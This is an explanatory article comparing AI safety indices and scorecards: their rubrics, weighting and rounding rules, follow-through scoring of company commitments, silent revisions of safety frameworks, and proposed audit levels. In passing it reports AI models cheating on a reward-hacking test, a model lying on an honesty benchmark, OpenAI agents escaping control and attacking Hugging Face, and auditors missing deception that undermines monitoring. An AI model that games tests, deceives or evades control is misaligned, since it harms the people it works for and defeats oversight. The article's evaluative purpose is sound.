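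Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 10% on this criterion, which added half a percentage point to each company's overall score. A company that raised its score on the criterion to 75% would gain another 3.25 points, and it could do so by adding a few good pages of explanation to its framework, without running any new tests. Explaining why a risk is out of scope is useful, but a company can improve its score on this kind of rubric through writing alone.

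Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, the Emirati company G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues accept that these low scores partly reflect how new the field is compared with aviation. However, a company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would score a little over 50%, more than double what most of them scored.

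The gap between the best and the typical framework is widest on governance. A company that adopted all the best provisions would score 75% on those criteria, while the median is 20%. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, although internal audit is common in other industries.

Stelling and colleagues say that they assess the presence of commitments rather than their quality. A company could score well for setting danger thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring auditors who lacked the necessary expertise. But their scale distinguishes sparse from substantial detail, and "may" from "will", so in practice they grade how complete, specific and firm a commitment is. They can't use it to grade whether the commitment would work, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers are free to consider.

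The rubric's main advantage is that anyone can challenge an individual score. Each of the 780 scores, covering twelve companies on 65 criteria, comes with quotations from the framework, the scorers' reasoning and suggestions for improvement. This matters especially for G42, which came third, because SaferAI helped to write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and readers can compare G42's scores with the passages behind them. Even if the scoring was fair, G42 had help from people who knew what a good score required.

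The scores still involve judgement because the boundary between 25% and 50% is not sharp. One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed all the results for consistency. This review catches mistakes, but reviewers may be inclined to accept the scores they are given. The Stanford team used two separate scorers, which is a better way to test whether different people applying the criteria reach the same scores.

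AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman launched in April 2024, was a precedent for some of SaferAI's approach. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes the project as unfunded and entirely his own work. He listed actions that developers should take to improve safety and scored companies on them. An early critic said his weights put too much emphasis on AI systems escaping human control and too little on biological weapons. Stein-Perlman announced a new scorecard in May 2025 in the site's newsletter, also called *AI Lab Watch*. He last updated the site in September 2025, but the Future of Life Institute still uses his record of companies' safety research.

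### Three ways to combine the same grades

Anthropic's and Meta's domain grades show how much a company's overall grade depends on the rule for combining them. In the order of the table above, Anthropic's letter grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, for a total of 15.3. Meta's are worth 1.3, 0.7, 1.7, 0, 1.3 and 1.3, for a total of 6.3.

| Rule | Anthropic | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
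| Plain average of six domains | 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55 | 6.3 ÷ 6 = 1.05 |
| Existential safety counts twice | 16.6 ÷ 7 = 2.37 | 6.3 ÷ 7 = 0.90 |
| Overall grade cannot exceed the lowest domain grade | 1.3 (D+) | 0 (F) |

The plain averages are lower than the published scores of 2.66 and 1.32, probably because the letter grades are rounded down. The Future of Life Institute calls the values on its scale grade boundaries, so a domain score of 2.65 would appear as a C+ (2.3) because it falls short of a B- (2.7). Recalculating the average from the letters loses these fractions. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, some recalculated averages should be too high, but they are too low for all nine companies, by between 0.06 and 0.31 points.

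These lost fractions explain why Z.ai ranks 0.01 points above Alibaba Cloud, even though Alibaba Cloud's letter grades match Z.ai's in five domains and are higher in the sixth. Mistral has an F in five domains, but its overall score is high enough that its reviewers must have given it partial credit in at least two of them.

Rounding also affects the headline result that three companies failed. Rounding to the nearest letter would give xAI (0.65) and DeepSeek (0.47) a D-, and only Mistral would fail. Anthropic would have a B-. Either convention is reasonable, but the numbers deserve more weight than the letters.

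Doubling the weight of existential safety lowers both companies' scores without changing their order. Reweighting the domains can hardly change the order of the top four, because in every domain Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's. Risk assessment is the only domain where the institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic, although both have a C+. Anthropic would lose first place only if that domain dominated the index.

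Weights matter more lower in the ranking. Meta did worse than Alibaba Cloud on current harms and the same or better in every other domain. Based on the published letter grades, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta if current harms counted more than 3.2 times as much as each of the other domains. Few people would choose such an extreme weight, but someone who thinks an index should mainly reflect harm that has already happened might.

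The third rule changes the results much more. The six companies with an F for existential safety would all fail, including Meta, which is fourth under the current rule. Averaging domains lets strength in one make up for weakness in another, but safety often depends on the weakest part. For example, a company that cannot control a dangerous model does not make up for that by publishing its system prompts.

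However, this rule discards most of the information in the domain grades. Meta and Mistral would get the same grade despite large differences in five domains, and Anthropic would tie with OpenAI. A company with an F in one domain would gain nothing by improving in the others. Because only the lowest grade counts, one harsh reviewer could also decide the result. And if the reviewers of existential safety are right that no company has an adequate plan, the combined grades would mostly reflect that judgement.

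A milder version would keep the average but cap the overall grade at a D for any company that fails a domain. Meta would drop from a D+ to a D, and no other company's letter would change. The cap would stop a company from earning a respectable grade while ignoring an entire subject. Whichever rule an index uses, publishing the domain scores as decimals would let readers combine them by a different rule.

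### What divides ESG ratings

Investors have faced a similar problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ratings of six agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 0 means that two agencies' ratings are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. An investor could therefore get quite different advice from different agencies.

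To find out why, the researchers sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories and divided the disagreement into three sources. Scope is the choice of what to rate, such as whether to include lobbying. Measurement is how an agency assesses something that others also assess. For example, one agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from employees. Weight is how much each category counts towards the total. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

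This suggests that arguments about weights can be a distraction. If two agencies disagree about how well a company treats its staff, giving that category the same weight won't make their ratings agree. Weights also have little effect in the AI Safety Index, where the leading companies keep their order under almost any weighting. But the percentages come from agencies that rate far more companies, using much more standardised data, so they may not apply to AI.

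The researchers also found that an agency's overall view of a company seemed to influence the scores it gave that company in individual categories. The same could happen in AI indices, because reviewers know which company they are grading. A reviewer who already thinks of Anthropic as careful, or xAI as careless, may interpret an ambiguous passage to fit that view. Removing company names from the evidence would help in principle, but most experts would still recognise the larger companies.

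All three sources of disagreement (weight, measurement and scope) appear in how AI indices treat whistleblowing. Wan and colleagues give it one point in 100 in the Stanford index, while it could account for about an eighth of the score in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The Stanford team checks what a company discloses about protecting whistleblowers, while the institute's panel judges how good the policy is. Only the institute examines how a company has treated past whistleblowers.

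### How AI indices place the companies they share

Eight companies appear in both the Stanford index and the AI Safety Index, and five of them also appear in the ranking by Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | Stanford index (of 100) | AI Safety Index (of 4.3) | Stelling and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 | 34% |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 | 20% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 | 33% |
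| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 | Not scored |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 | 21% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 | Not scored |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 | Not scored |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 | 16% |

The first two indices rank companies similarly despite their different aims. Eight companies make 28 pairs, and both indices put the same company ahead in 23 of them, whereas two unrelated rankings would agree on about 14. Anthropic comes first among the shared companies in all three columns.

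DeepSeek accounts for three of the five disagreements. It ranks above Meta, Alibaba and xAI in the Stanford index but below all three in the AI Safety Index. Much of this is due to differences in scope. Almost all of DeepSeek's Stanford points came from subjects other than risks and mitigations, such as data, computing power and access to the model. The AI Safety Index covers few of those subjects, and DeepSeek has no safety framework to grade. Neither ranking is wrong, because a researcher who wants to know how DeepSeek built its models needs different information from a regulator who wants to know how it handles severe risks.

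The order of Google DeepMind and Meta is harder to explain. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead by one percentage point, while the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch both put Google DeepMind well ahead (20% to 5% on AI Lab Watch). Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider scope of the other two scorecards, which include evidence such as research and system cards. They preferred Meta's framework because it makes more explicit commitments to risk modelling and to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

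But Google DeepMind also scores higher than Meta in the AI Safety Index's safety frameworks domain, by a C to a C-. The two organisations were judging the same kind of document there, so scope can't fully explain the result. Google DeepMind has since updated its framework, which may account for the difference. The panel may also have rewarded features that the rubric does not, such as the way Google DeepMind ties its protections against theft to an outside set of security levels. The difference could also be noise, since the companies are only one percentage point apart under the rubric and one grade step apart in the index.

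The two assessments differ more in their scores than in their rankings. Anthropic's framework earned a B- from the panel, which sounds fairly good, but only 34% from Stelling and colleagues. The panel graded a newer version, but the difference in standards probably explains more of the gap. Stelling and colleagues deliberately compare AI companies with an ideal drawn from industries that have managed serious risks for decades. Readers can use either result to see which framework is better, but to judge whether the best one is good enough, they need to look at what each scorer counted as good.

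Disagreement is more worrying when two scorers apply the same criterion to the same version of the same document and get different answers. Either at least one of them has misread the document, or the criterion is too vague. Publishing scores and reasons for each criterion, as Stelling and colleagues do, lets readers find such cases. The AI Safety Index keeps individual grades confidential, which makes them much harder to find.

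Agreement between indices can also mislead, because they are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute draws on SaferAI's criteria and evidence, AI Lab Watch's record of research and Stanford's safety benchmarks. The indices all rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves, so a company that described its practices too favourably could score well in every one.

Tests of models' behaviour provide a partial check because they don't depend on companies' descriptions. iAfrica reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places on Gray Swan's test of reward hacking. This fits the two companies' high positions in the AI Safety Index. Google's result fits its rankings less well, because Google ranks above xAI in all three indices but its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than xAI's Grok 4.7, which cheated 50.9% of the time.

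## Scoring whether organisations did what they published

In August 2025 xAI published a safety framework with an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher describes the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that tracks whether AI companies follow their own policies.

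A reviewer who graded only the framework would have given xAI credit for the rule, because it includes a test, a number and a consequence. This is the best argument for scoring follow-through. A company gains goodwill when it publishes a promise, but the sacrifices needed to keep the promise, such as delaying a release, come later. If nobody checks, companies can gain the goodwill without making those sacrifices.

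Follow-through scoring also requires less agreement about what good practice is. Experts could disagree about whether 50% is the right limit on MASK and still agree that 71.9% exceeds it. Because xAI chose the limit itself, it can't complain that outsiders imposed an unsuitable standard, as Mistral did about the AI Safety Index.

The argument is stronger now that California law binds large developers to their frameworks, because breaking a commitment may also break the law.

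### Building an indicator

A follow-through indicator starts with a dated commitment that a company could visibly break. "We take safety seriously" is no use, because nothing would count as breaking it. The scorer then works out what evidence the company would produce by keeping the commitment, which kinds to accept, and what to do if there is none.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a case that shows each step. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the policy document that California's law requires. The framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk and assigning each risk a tier from one to three.

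| Part of the indicator | OpenAI's risk tiers |
| --- | --- |
| Commitment | Assign every new model a tier for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control |
| When it falls due | At each major release since May 2026: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September |
| Expected trace | Four tiers per model |
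| Accepted evidence | A system card or another dated document from OpenAI |
| Evidence found by mid-September 2026 | No tiers in any of the three system cards |
| Result | Not evidenced, for all three models |

"Not evidenced" is a more careful result than "broken", because OpenAI may have assigned the tiers it promised without publishing them. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI also broke California's law, which separately requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and it did assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework. But the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control, so readers have no rating for the risk that OpenAI's agents demonstrated when they attacked Hugging Face.

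Many safety commitments are conditional, so a company can also dispute a bad score by arguing that the condition wasn't met. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this classification triggered extra safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not (Fortune, 2026). Gallagher notes that OpenAI admits it has no robust way to test for that ability. xAI similarly defended Grok Code Fast 1 by disputing what the rule covered, not the model's score. Scorers can reduce these disputes by publishing their reading of each condition in advance and asking the company to raise any objections before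 the next release.

A yes/no indicator also works badly for promises that are only partly kept. In September 2026, OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Researchers told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that this pledge was far broader than the programme the company announced in November. If the pledge were split into parts, such as access to staff, internal messages and unreleased models, a scorer could credit the company for what it delivered.

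### What to do when there is no evidence

The treatment of missing evidence can matter more than any other design choice. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a good test because it lists the company's obligations one by one. They made the agreement, published as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), when OpenAI restructured. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that calls the restructuring a major loss for the public, reviewed 20 of the commitments in a September update. Its signatories come from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI.

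They rated five commitments "compliant" and eight "presumed compliant", which meant they had seen no sign of a breach but usually had no direct proof of compliance. They rated three "potentially noncompliant", one "partially compliant" and one "compliance uncertain", and left two "to be determined" because the deadline had not passed. They did not turn these ratings into a score, but a scorer could do so in several ways.

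| Rule | Commitments kept | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count only "compliant" | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Count "presumed compliant" as well | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Count both, and leave out the two not yet due | 13 of 18 | 72% |

OpenAI's score would nearly triple between the first rule and the last, with no change in what anybody knows about its conduct.

How to score missing evidence depends on what public evidence a kept promise would produce. OpenAI's non-profit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes of control. No such change is known to have happened, so the lack of a notice should not count against it. Directors who sit on both boards must complete annual training, but the signatories say they would not expect public confirmation. A scorer should probably leave that commitment out and list it as impossible to check from outside. The company must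 also publish an annual report on progress towards its mission, and that commitment should score zero if the deadline passes without a report.

Some of the best evidence of whether OpenAI did what it published came from testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial. The non-profit's safety committee has the power to halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. Testimony under oath is stronger evidence than a blog post because lying has legal consequences, but it is rare, so an index cannot count on having it for every company.

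### Policy and performance in older indices

Indices in other industries have dealt with this problem by scoring promises and performance separately. The Access to Medicine Index ranks large drug companies on what they do to get their products to people in poorer countries, and several of its editions gave separate scores for commitments, transparency and performance. A company would earn credit under commitments for pledging to let other manufacturers make a patented drug, and under performance for granting the licences. Readers could then see which companies scored better on commitments than on performance.

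Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecommunications companies since 2015. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) cite it as a precedent in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* because it examines both companies' promises on users' rights and "the mechanisms they have in place to ensure those promises are kept". Its indicators often come in pairs. For example, one covers how a company handles government demands for users' data, and another covers figures on the demands it received and complied with.

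AI indices could easily copy this pairing, and the Stanford index already uses it in its two indicators on enforcing usage policies. The figures are better evidence of performance than a policy is, but they aren't proof because they still come from the company.

### The White House commitments

The fullest attempt to score AI companies in this way covers eight voluntary commitments that the White House secured in 2023, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Fifteen companies signed in 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang and colleagues used the original wording to break the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, then checked each one against evidence the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

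Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores, compared with 89.4% for the scorers of the latest Stanford index. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as the companies' promise to empower their trust and safety teams, which deal with misuse. The researchers decided that a company must name such a team and show that the team has adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection met that standard, but many more companies could have passed under a different reasonable reading.

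The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores for individual commitments varied just as widely.

| Commitment | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Watermarking and tracing the origin of content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
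| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The top score, for watermarking, is partly a result of the scoring rules. Half of the companies earned full points because they made no models that produce sound or images, and so had nothing to watermark. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Similarly, all 16 companies earned a point for taking part in an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. Such points raise the average without showing that any company changed its practices.

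Wang and colleagues give the lowest score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The gap is entirely due to Palantir, which they list among the 11 companies that scored zero but show with full marks in their table of scores. The 17% figure fits their statement that no company got full marks. The discrepancy has little effect on the overall average, which their abstract on the journal's site gives as 52%. Anyone can trace the discrepancy to Palantir because the team published all 480 scores.

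### Why the White House scores don't measure compliance

A score of zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored zero on them.

Model weight security is the clearest example. A company with excellent defences has good reason not to describe them to potential thieves, but if it stays silent, it scores the same as a company with no defences. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to meet two of the three indicators, so the need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse a low score. Even so, the 17% doesn't measure how well AI companies protect their models.

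A point can also be misleading, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company was doing something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers used only what companies had deliberately published, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. This treats companies equally, since each controls its own evidence, but it means a company can't lose a point when somebody catches it breaking a promise.

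Even solid evidence that a company did what it promised would not show that it acted because of the promise. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but they all had a commercial reason to do so. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet it and whether they would have done it anyway. Anthropic already has a web page that links its commitments to its actions. Such a page makes the scorer's search much easier, though the company still chooses what goes on it.

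### Trackers and the OpenAI report card

Watchdogs can respond to a broken promise within days, long before the next edition of an index. The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker covers the 16 companies that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit. Most of them had not met every part of the promise by February 2025, according to the organisation's press release in *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Its other tracker, Watchtower, follows changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them.

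One of the Watchtower cases concerns Google, which has committed to run safety evaluations whenever an update materially improves performance. On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations. Gallagher writes that a spokesperson first said the evaluations of the older model applied, and later added that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own system card, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on a new model. Google may well have kept its promise to test the model, but for that week the only public evidence was the spokesperson's statement.

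Trackers are useful for finding individual cases but much less useful for comparing companies. They record apparent breaches but seldom the promises companies keep, so a watchdog has more to find at a company with many specific policies. The Midas Project also campaigns for stronger rules, which is a reason to read the company's reply alongside each entry.

The *OpenAI Report Card* appeared in October 2026, a year after the agreement with Bonta. Its publisher is probably EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that CalMatters describes as more than 60 California non-profits. The report card refers to a letter its publisher sent Bonta in May 2026, and an Economic Security Project press release describes a letter in which the coalition asked him to evaluate whether OpenAI was following the agreement.

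The *OpenAI Report Card* gives verdicts in words, which mix several kinds of judgement. Its verdict on Christiano's appointment to the board scores follow-through, because it tests one term of the agreement. Its verdict on safety is that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and has since dismantled safety teams. These serious criticisms mostly concern the quality of OpenAI's practice, not whether it kept a particular term. The agreement does require OpenAI to give the non-profit adequate staff and resources. On that term, the report card cites outside doubts and concludes only that OpenAI's record suggests it might not have done so. The September list from Not For Private Gain is a more useful record of compliance, because each rating applies to one numbered obligation.

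### Promises that change between versions

Scorers also have to decide which version of a promise to hold a company to. A silent revision is a material change that a company does not identify in its own account of the revision. If a company weakens a commitment this way, a scorer who works from the current text will mistake the weaker version for the original promise.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often this happens. He collected 43 versions of the safety frameworks of 12 developers, and every changelog, announcement or marked-up copy the developers had published to explain their revisions. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions. He compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, tracing 710 commitments in all. He counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequence, or if it altered what the developer would disclose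 or who was responsible.

Each material change then went into one of three groups. It was announced if a reader of the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or the type of commitment, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it was silent. Zhu calculated two rates:

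Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a developer's old framework contains 20 commitments. The new version keeps 12 unchanged, weakens five, strengthens one, removes two and adds two, which makes ten material changes. The changelog describes both additions, the strengthened commitment and one of the weakened ones, so four changes are announced. The line "we updated our testing requirements" covers three more weakened commitments but doesn't reveal that they are now weaker. The changelog omits the last weakened commitment and both removals. The strict rate counts the three vaguely described changes and the three omitted ones, giving (3 + 3) ÷ 10, or 60%. The lenient rate counts only the omitted ones, giving 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

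Eight of the 12 pairs of old and new versions came with some account of the revision. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both kinds, is 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30%. Google DeepMind had defined a threshold for AI research as acceleration well beyond the rates of 2020 to 2024, with a doubling as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates", although the announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling external research and government access. The new version leaves this to its discretion, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentions the change.

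Of the changes developers made to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent document. Under the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. This could be evidence of decoupling, a gap between the policies an organisation displays and the work it does. But Zhu does not claim that anyone intended to hide anything, and the people who write changelogs may simply be more interested in what they have added.

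The figure of 75% for the share of changes that were weakenings leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as changes too, the share falls to 48%. Meta, for example, weakened or removed 11 commitments in its 2026 revision, strengthened 13 and added 57. The 75% figure alone therefore gives too bleak a picture of how the frameworks changed overall.

The rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. In the invented example, if the coder counted the three testing commitments as one, eight material changes would remain and the strict rate would fall to 4 ÷ 8, or 50%. Zhu's strict rate falls to 49% when he counts sections of a framework instead of individual commitments.

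xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate. An index that used the measure this way would reward a developer for explaining nothing. If all 88 of xAI's material changes counted as silent, the strict rate across the 12 pairs would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

The most serious limit is that Zhu alone designed the measure, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the documents independently. He used Claude models for the first pass and the checks, and Anthropic, which makes them, is one of the developers in the study. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, they agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material but less well on whether the developer had announced them (about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and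 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the finding that most changes are at least partly unannounced looks fairly robust. The lenient rate is less certain, because Zhu moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced while checking his results.

A marked-up copy showing every edit solves most of the problem of tracking changes between versions. Anthropic has published one for five revisions of its scaling policy, but not for the largest, version 3.0. Where developers don't provide one, an index's compilers can archive and compare the versions. They should also state which version they scored.

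### Ten specific promises or three vague ones

Even with good evidence, the ranking depends on how the scorer adds up the results. A hypothetical developer, Alder, makes ten specific commitments, such as naming its outside testers before every release, and provides evidence that it kept seven. Another, Birch, promises to invest in safety research, work with outside experts and protect its models. It publishes a short post about each, so it has evidence for all three.

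A third way to score them is to check both against a fixed list of ten practices, regardless of how many promises each made. Suppose eight of Alder's commitments are on the list and Alder has evidence for six, so it earns six points. Birch earns two points, because its post about experts names the testers and its post about security describes who can access its model weights. Its promise to invest in research is too vague to match anything on the list.

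| Rule | Alder | Birch | Who comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of commitments evidenced | 7 | 3 | Alder |
| Share of commitments evidenced | 70% | 100% | Birch |
| Practices evidenced from a fixed list of ten | 6 | 2 | Alder |

The share is the most natural measure of whether a company keeps its word, but also the easiest to manipulate. Alder could score 100% the following year just by deleting its three unproven commitments. This is a realistic worry, since reviewers for the latest AI Safety Index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at set levels of danger, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

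Counting kept promises gives companies no reason to delete promises, but it rewards them for making many trivial ones. Scoring companies against a fixed list of ten practices avoids both problems, because deleting promises or adding easy ones doesn't change the score. However, the compilers have to choose the practices, which brings back the disagreements about quality that follow-through scoring was meant to avoid. A fixed list can also suit some companies badly. The White House study, which in effect used one, scored companies on protecting model weights even if they developed few models of their own.

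The most informative option is to publish the share and the fixed-list score side by side, so that Birch's 100% appears next to its two out of ten. The index could also keep a withdrawn commitment in the calculation for a year or two, unless the company gives a public reason for dropping it. This would prevent Alder from quickly raising its share from 70% to 100% by withdrawing commitments.

### Does it punish ambition and candour?

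Critics of follow-through scoring argue that it discourages ambitious promises, because a company that aims high will sometimes fall short while one that promises little is safe. The example of Alder and Birch shows that the share has this effect but the other two rules do not.

There is some evidence that companies promise less when breaking a promise has worse consequences, though it comes from a case of legal pressure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes working with third parties to evaluate models. But Not For Private Gain points out that in the Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". An index would also discourage ambitious promises, though probably less, because it has much less power than a state.

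The objection about candour is that a company loses points by admitting a failure and keeps them by staying quiet. Whether this happens depends on how the index treats missing evidence. Suppose two developers each make ten commitments, keep seven and have good evidence of doing so, and break three. One promptly reports its three lapses, their causes and what it has changed, while the other says nothing about its lapses.

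| Rule | Reports its lapses | Says nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No evidence scores zero | 7 | 7 |
| No evidence counts as kept | 7 | 10 |
| No evidence scores zero, and a self-reported lapse earns half a point | 8.5 | 7 |

The objection holds for the second rule, which gives a perfect score to a company that reports nothing. Under the first rule, admitting a lapse doesn't change a company's score, but it will still bring bad headlines. The third rule gives companies an incentive to report.

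If a company gets half a point for reporting its own lapse, it could break an expensive promise on purpose and collect the credit every year. The index could prevent this by giving credit only for the first lapse on each commitment, and only if the company explains what it will change. The next edition would check whether it had made the change. If an outsider discovers a lapse that the company knew about and didn't report, the score for that commitment should fall below zero, so that hiding a lapse scores worse than having no evidence.

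Organisations that disclose only some of their lapses are the hardest to score. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published technical reports and began disclosing other incidents voluntarily, and an index that rewarded self-reporting would have given it credit. But when California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the state said the company had admitted to Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. OpenAI told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that its effort to understand such behaviour had been "extensive and transparent", and no court has ruled on the state's claims. If the figure is right, a scorer counting self-reported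 lapses could not have known how many were missing. An index should therefore be ready to withdraw credit for self-reporting if a fuller record comes out.

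## The case for independent checks before ranking

People who compile an index can't demand the kind of information that California says OpenAI gave its attorney general. They work mostly from what developers choose to publish.

Supporters of independent checks argue that scoring unverified claims rewards persuasive writing. Suppose two developers each say they thoroughly tested a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. One spent two months on the tests, while the other spent two days and had a skilled writer describe them. If nobody examines the test records, both can earn the same score. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that in such a market, responsible developers pay for expensive safety work while less cautious ones make similar claims for less.

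A ranking can also make an unchecked claim more credible. Most readers are sceptical when a developer praises its own tests. A B- from a panel of experts looks like an outside judgement of the tests, even if the panel saw only the developer's description of them. The developer can then quote the grade in its marketing, as IBM does with its Stanford score.

A strict index would rank only claims that an independent party had checked, while a milder one would rank everything but give unchecked claims less weight. Either rule matters most for scores on quality and follow-through, since anyone can already confirm a presence score.

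### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which outsiders verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards, using information the developer doesn't publish. They define four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in how much the auditor must take on trust. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss |
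| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; abilities that take skill to draw out |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems, test logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and staff from several teams | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
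| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records of the company's computing, plus unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

At the limited level of assurance, an auditor might spend three weeks testing a model and report no sign that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the moderate level, the auditor would also repeat some of the developer's own tests and confirm that the tested model was the one the developer released. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as the minimum for all frontier developers and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider high assurance very difficult at present,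 and very high assurance infeasible.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can still give a misleading picture of its developer. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal, so an audit of only OpenAI's public products could have missed the danger.

Developers may pay for these audits, which gives auditors a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues say the fee should never depend on the findings and lead auditors should own no shares in the company. For high assurance, they say the money must come from someone other than the developer. The developer's board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary of its scope, level of assurance and conclusions. An index could use that summary, along with any note that the developer had refused access to something.

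Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organisations that evaluate AI developers, contributed to the paper. These organisations could gain work from a market in audits, but their staff know better than most people what access auditors need.

### Evaluators inside the companies

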